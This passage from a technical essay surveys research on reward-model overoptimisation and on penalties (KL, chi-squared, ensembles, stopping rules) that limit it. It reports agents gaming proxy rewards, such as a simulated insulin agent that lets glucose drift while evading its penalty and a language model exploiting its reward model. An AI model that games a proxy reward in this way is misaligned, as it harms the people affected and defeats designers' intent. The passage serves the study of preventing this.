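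Quantilisers partly share this problem. The theorem is about KL divergence, but its proof shows that the imitator gives each course of action at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the probability that the high-scoring policy gives it. The high-scoring policy therefore satisfies a quantiliser's limit whenever $q$ is $2^{-\Delta}$ or less. The quantiliser has the highest estimated utility of all policies within its limit, so it would score at least as well on the proxy.

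A larger $q$ still keeps the dangerous plans rare if the imitator gives them little more than this minimum probability. However, the quantiliser's guarantee is relative to the imitator, and the people may be much safer than the imitator. At $q=0.1$, the quantiliser takes Action 3 a fifth of the time, although the people in this example never do. A quantiliser limited to $1/q$ times the pessimistic probabilities would avoid Action 3.

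### Overoptimisation, ensembles and when to stop

Long before these theorems, developers had seen language models get worse when trained harder on a learned reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) made the standard measurement of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They treated one reward model as the truth, trained smaller proxies to imitate it, and optimised a language model against the proxies. According to Cohen and colleagues, the true score rose and then fell along a roughly quadratic curve as the optimised model moved away from its starting point. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) adds that the effect was milder with larger proxies and more training data.

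This decline should not happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility. Kwa and colleagues therefore suspect that errors depend on true utility, so that responses with large errors tend to be bad. The proxies in the earlier study may also have had heavy-tailed errors, unlike the open models that Kwa and colleagues tested. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, a 2025 paper on the same kind of training, still describes early improvement followed by decline as typical.

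Because the "true" score comes from another model, researchers can measure it for millions of responses and see when the proxy stops tracking it. But a proxy trained to imitate a model differs from it mainly because of limited data and size. A proxy for people's values may also have errors that every model of those values shares, and researchers can't detect those errors with this experiment.

Ensembles have the same weakness. As Hahami and colleagues recount, Coste and colleagues (2024) tested the mean, the lowest score and the variance-penalised mean on ensembles of three to ten reward models, and found that the two pessimistic rules reduced overoptimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) reached similar conclusions for reinforcement learning and best-of-$n$ sampling, but found that the members of an ensemble can share the same faults. They also found that the lowest score can do worse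 than the mean when the ensemble is small or its members are too alike. Hahami and colleagues attribute this to the fact that taking the lowest score discards the other models' scores. For heavy-tailed rewards, where a formula based on exponentials is unstable, they suggest using the average of the worst few percent of scores instead.

Karwowski and colleagues used simulated worlds small enough to specify the true reward exactly, so they didn't need a substitute for it. They generated pairs of random reward functions, blended them to get proxies at various distances from the true reward, and optimised each proxy with increasing strength. Across 30,400 data points, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of cases.

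They also derived a rule for when to stop. Represent each policy by how often it visits each state and takes each action there, so that its total reward is linear in these frequencies and each reward function is a direction. Suppose designers know that the true reward lies within an angle $\theta$ of the proxy. If the next step of optimisation makes an angle $\varphi$ with the proxy, it makes an angle of at most $\varphi+\theta$ with the truth. The step can't reduce true reward as long as that sum is below 90 degrees, which is the same as

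$$\cos\varphi>\sin\theta.$$

The left-hand side is the gain in proxy reward per unit of movement, as a share of the largest possible gain. With $\theta=30°$, the agent should stop once this share drops to one half.

The rule prevented the decline in every experiment, but it stopped optimisation so early that the agent lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. If designers underestimate the angle $\theta$, the result can be as bad as optimising without any rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating $\theta$ by comparing the proxy with expert judgements, which again requires somebody who can recognise what the designers value. Their experiments with random rewards show that the decline is common in small worlds, but give little evidence of how often it would occur with a carefully designed proxy.

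### Chi-squared penalties

Several recent papers keep the idea of a penalty but replace the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence,

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_a\frac{\pi(a)^2}{\pi_0(a)}-1.$$

The penalty for moving probability $\delta$ onto an action that the trusted policy takes with probability $\varepsilon$ is now roughly $\delta^2/\varepsilon$. In the earlier table with $\varepsilon=1/x^2$, this penalty is 100 in every row, whereas the KL divergence shrank towards zero. The penalty for always taking Action 3 rises from 3.91 to 49, and the penalty for always taking Action 1 rises from 0.71 to 1.04.

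The advantage comes from a short inequality. Let the error $X$ have variance $\sigma_X^2$ under the trusted policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\mathbb E_\pi[X]-\mathbb E_{\pi_0}[X]=\mathbb E_{\pi_0}\Big[\Big(\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}-1\Big)\big(X-\mathbb E_{\pi_0}[X]\big)\Big]\le\sigma_X\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}.$$

A chi-squared penalty therefore limits the false gain whenever the errors have a finite variance, as many heavy-tailed errors do. Some other measures are even weaker than the KL divergence. The total variation distance depends on how much probability moves but not on how rare the action was. Cohen and colleagues show that if designers limit this distance, the agent shifts as much probability as the limit allows to actions that maximise the proxy.

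Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turned the idea into a guarantee about true reward. They assume that under the trusted policy, the proxy has a correlation of $r>0$ with the truth. Measuring both in standard deviations, one can write the proxy as $r$ times the truth plus $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times an uncorrelated error. Solving for the truth and applying the inequality to the error gives

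$$\text{true gain}\;\ge\;\frac1r\Big(\text{proxy gain}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}\Big).$$

In the running example, the average utility has a correlation of 0.67 with A and 0.07 with B. An agent that maximises average utility minus 0.03 times the chi-squared divergence takes Action 3 about 8.5 percent of the time, as does a KL-regularised agent at β = 0.125:

| Policy | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Expected utility if A is right | Expected utility if B is right |
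|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.743 | 0.265 |
| KL penalty | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.772 | 0.297 |
| Chi-squared penalty | 0.87 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.843 | 0.273 |

The chi-squared agent puts more of its effort into choosing between the two common actions. The formula guarantees the agent at least 0.800 if A is right but only 0.269 if B is right, because the average utility barely correlates with B under trusted behaviour.

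Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, derived the same penalty from a statistical argument. When a reward is learned from a fixed set of human comparisons, the number of comparisons needed to judge a policy reliably depends on how well the data cover its actions. They measure coverage by the average of $\pi/\pi_0$ under $\pi$, which is the chi-squared divergence plus 1. They show that a KL penalty is too weak to prevent overfitting. Their chi-squared method, a one-line change to direct preference optimisation, produces a policy that performs nearly as well as any policy the data cover well and is never much worse than the trusted one. The proof assumes that a true reward determines how likely people are to prefer each response. They prove that no method can give the same guarantee for preferences without that structure.

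*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) argues that the KL penalty restricts the policy too much, and proposes a penalty on the reward model's internal representation of the responses, which leaves the agent freer to change its wording. This is compatible with the criticism that the KL penalty is too weak, because KL divergence counts every change in the probabilities, harmless or not, yet grows only slowly for the rare exploits that matter most.

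Laidlaw and colleagues compared penalties in five settings, including a traffic simulator, a pandemic simulator and a simulated patient who needs insulin. They also varied what the penalty applied to. A penalty on actions compares what two policies do in each situation, while a penalty on states and actions also compares which situations they get into. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better:

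| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Language model | Grid world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared, actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL, states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | n/a | 6.86 |
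| Chi-squared, states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | n/a | 9.17 |

Every penalty prevented the collapse that occurred without one. Switching the penalty on actions from KL to chi-squared made little difference, while including states in the penalty helped more. In the glucose simulator, an agent that gave slightly less insulin at each step let the patient's glucose drift far outside the healthy range but incurred almost no penalty on its actions. For a language model that gives a single response, penalties with and without states are the same.

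The table shows each method at its best strength, but choosing that strength required the true reward, which designers would not have. In the language-model test, the "true" reward was again a larger reward model. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train an agent directly on this model for comparison because they had found that an agent could exploit it too, given enough optimisation.
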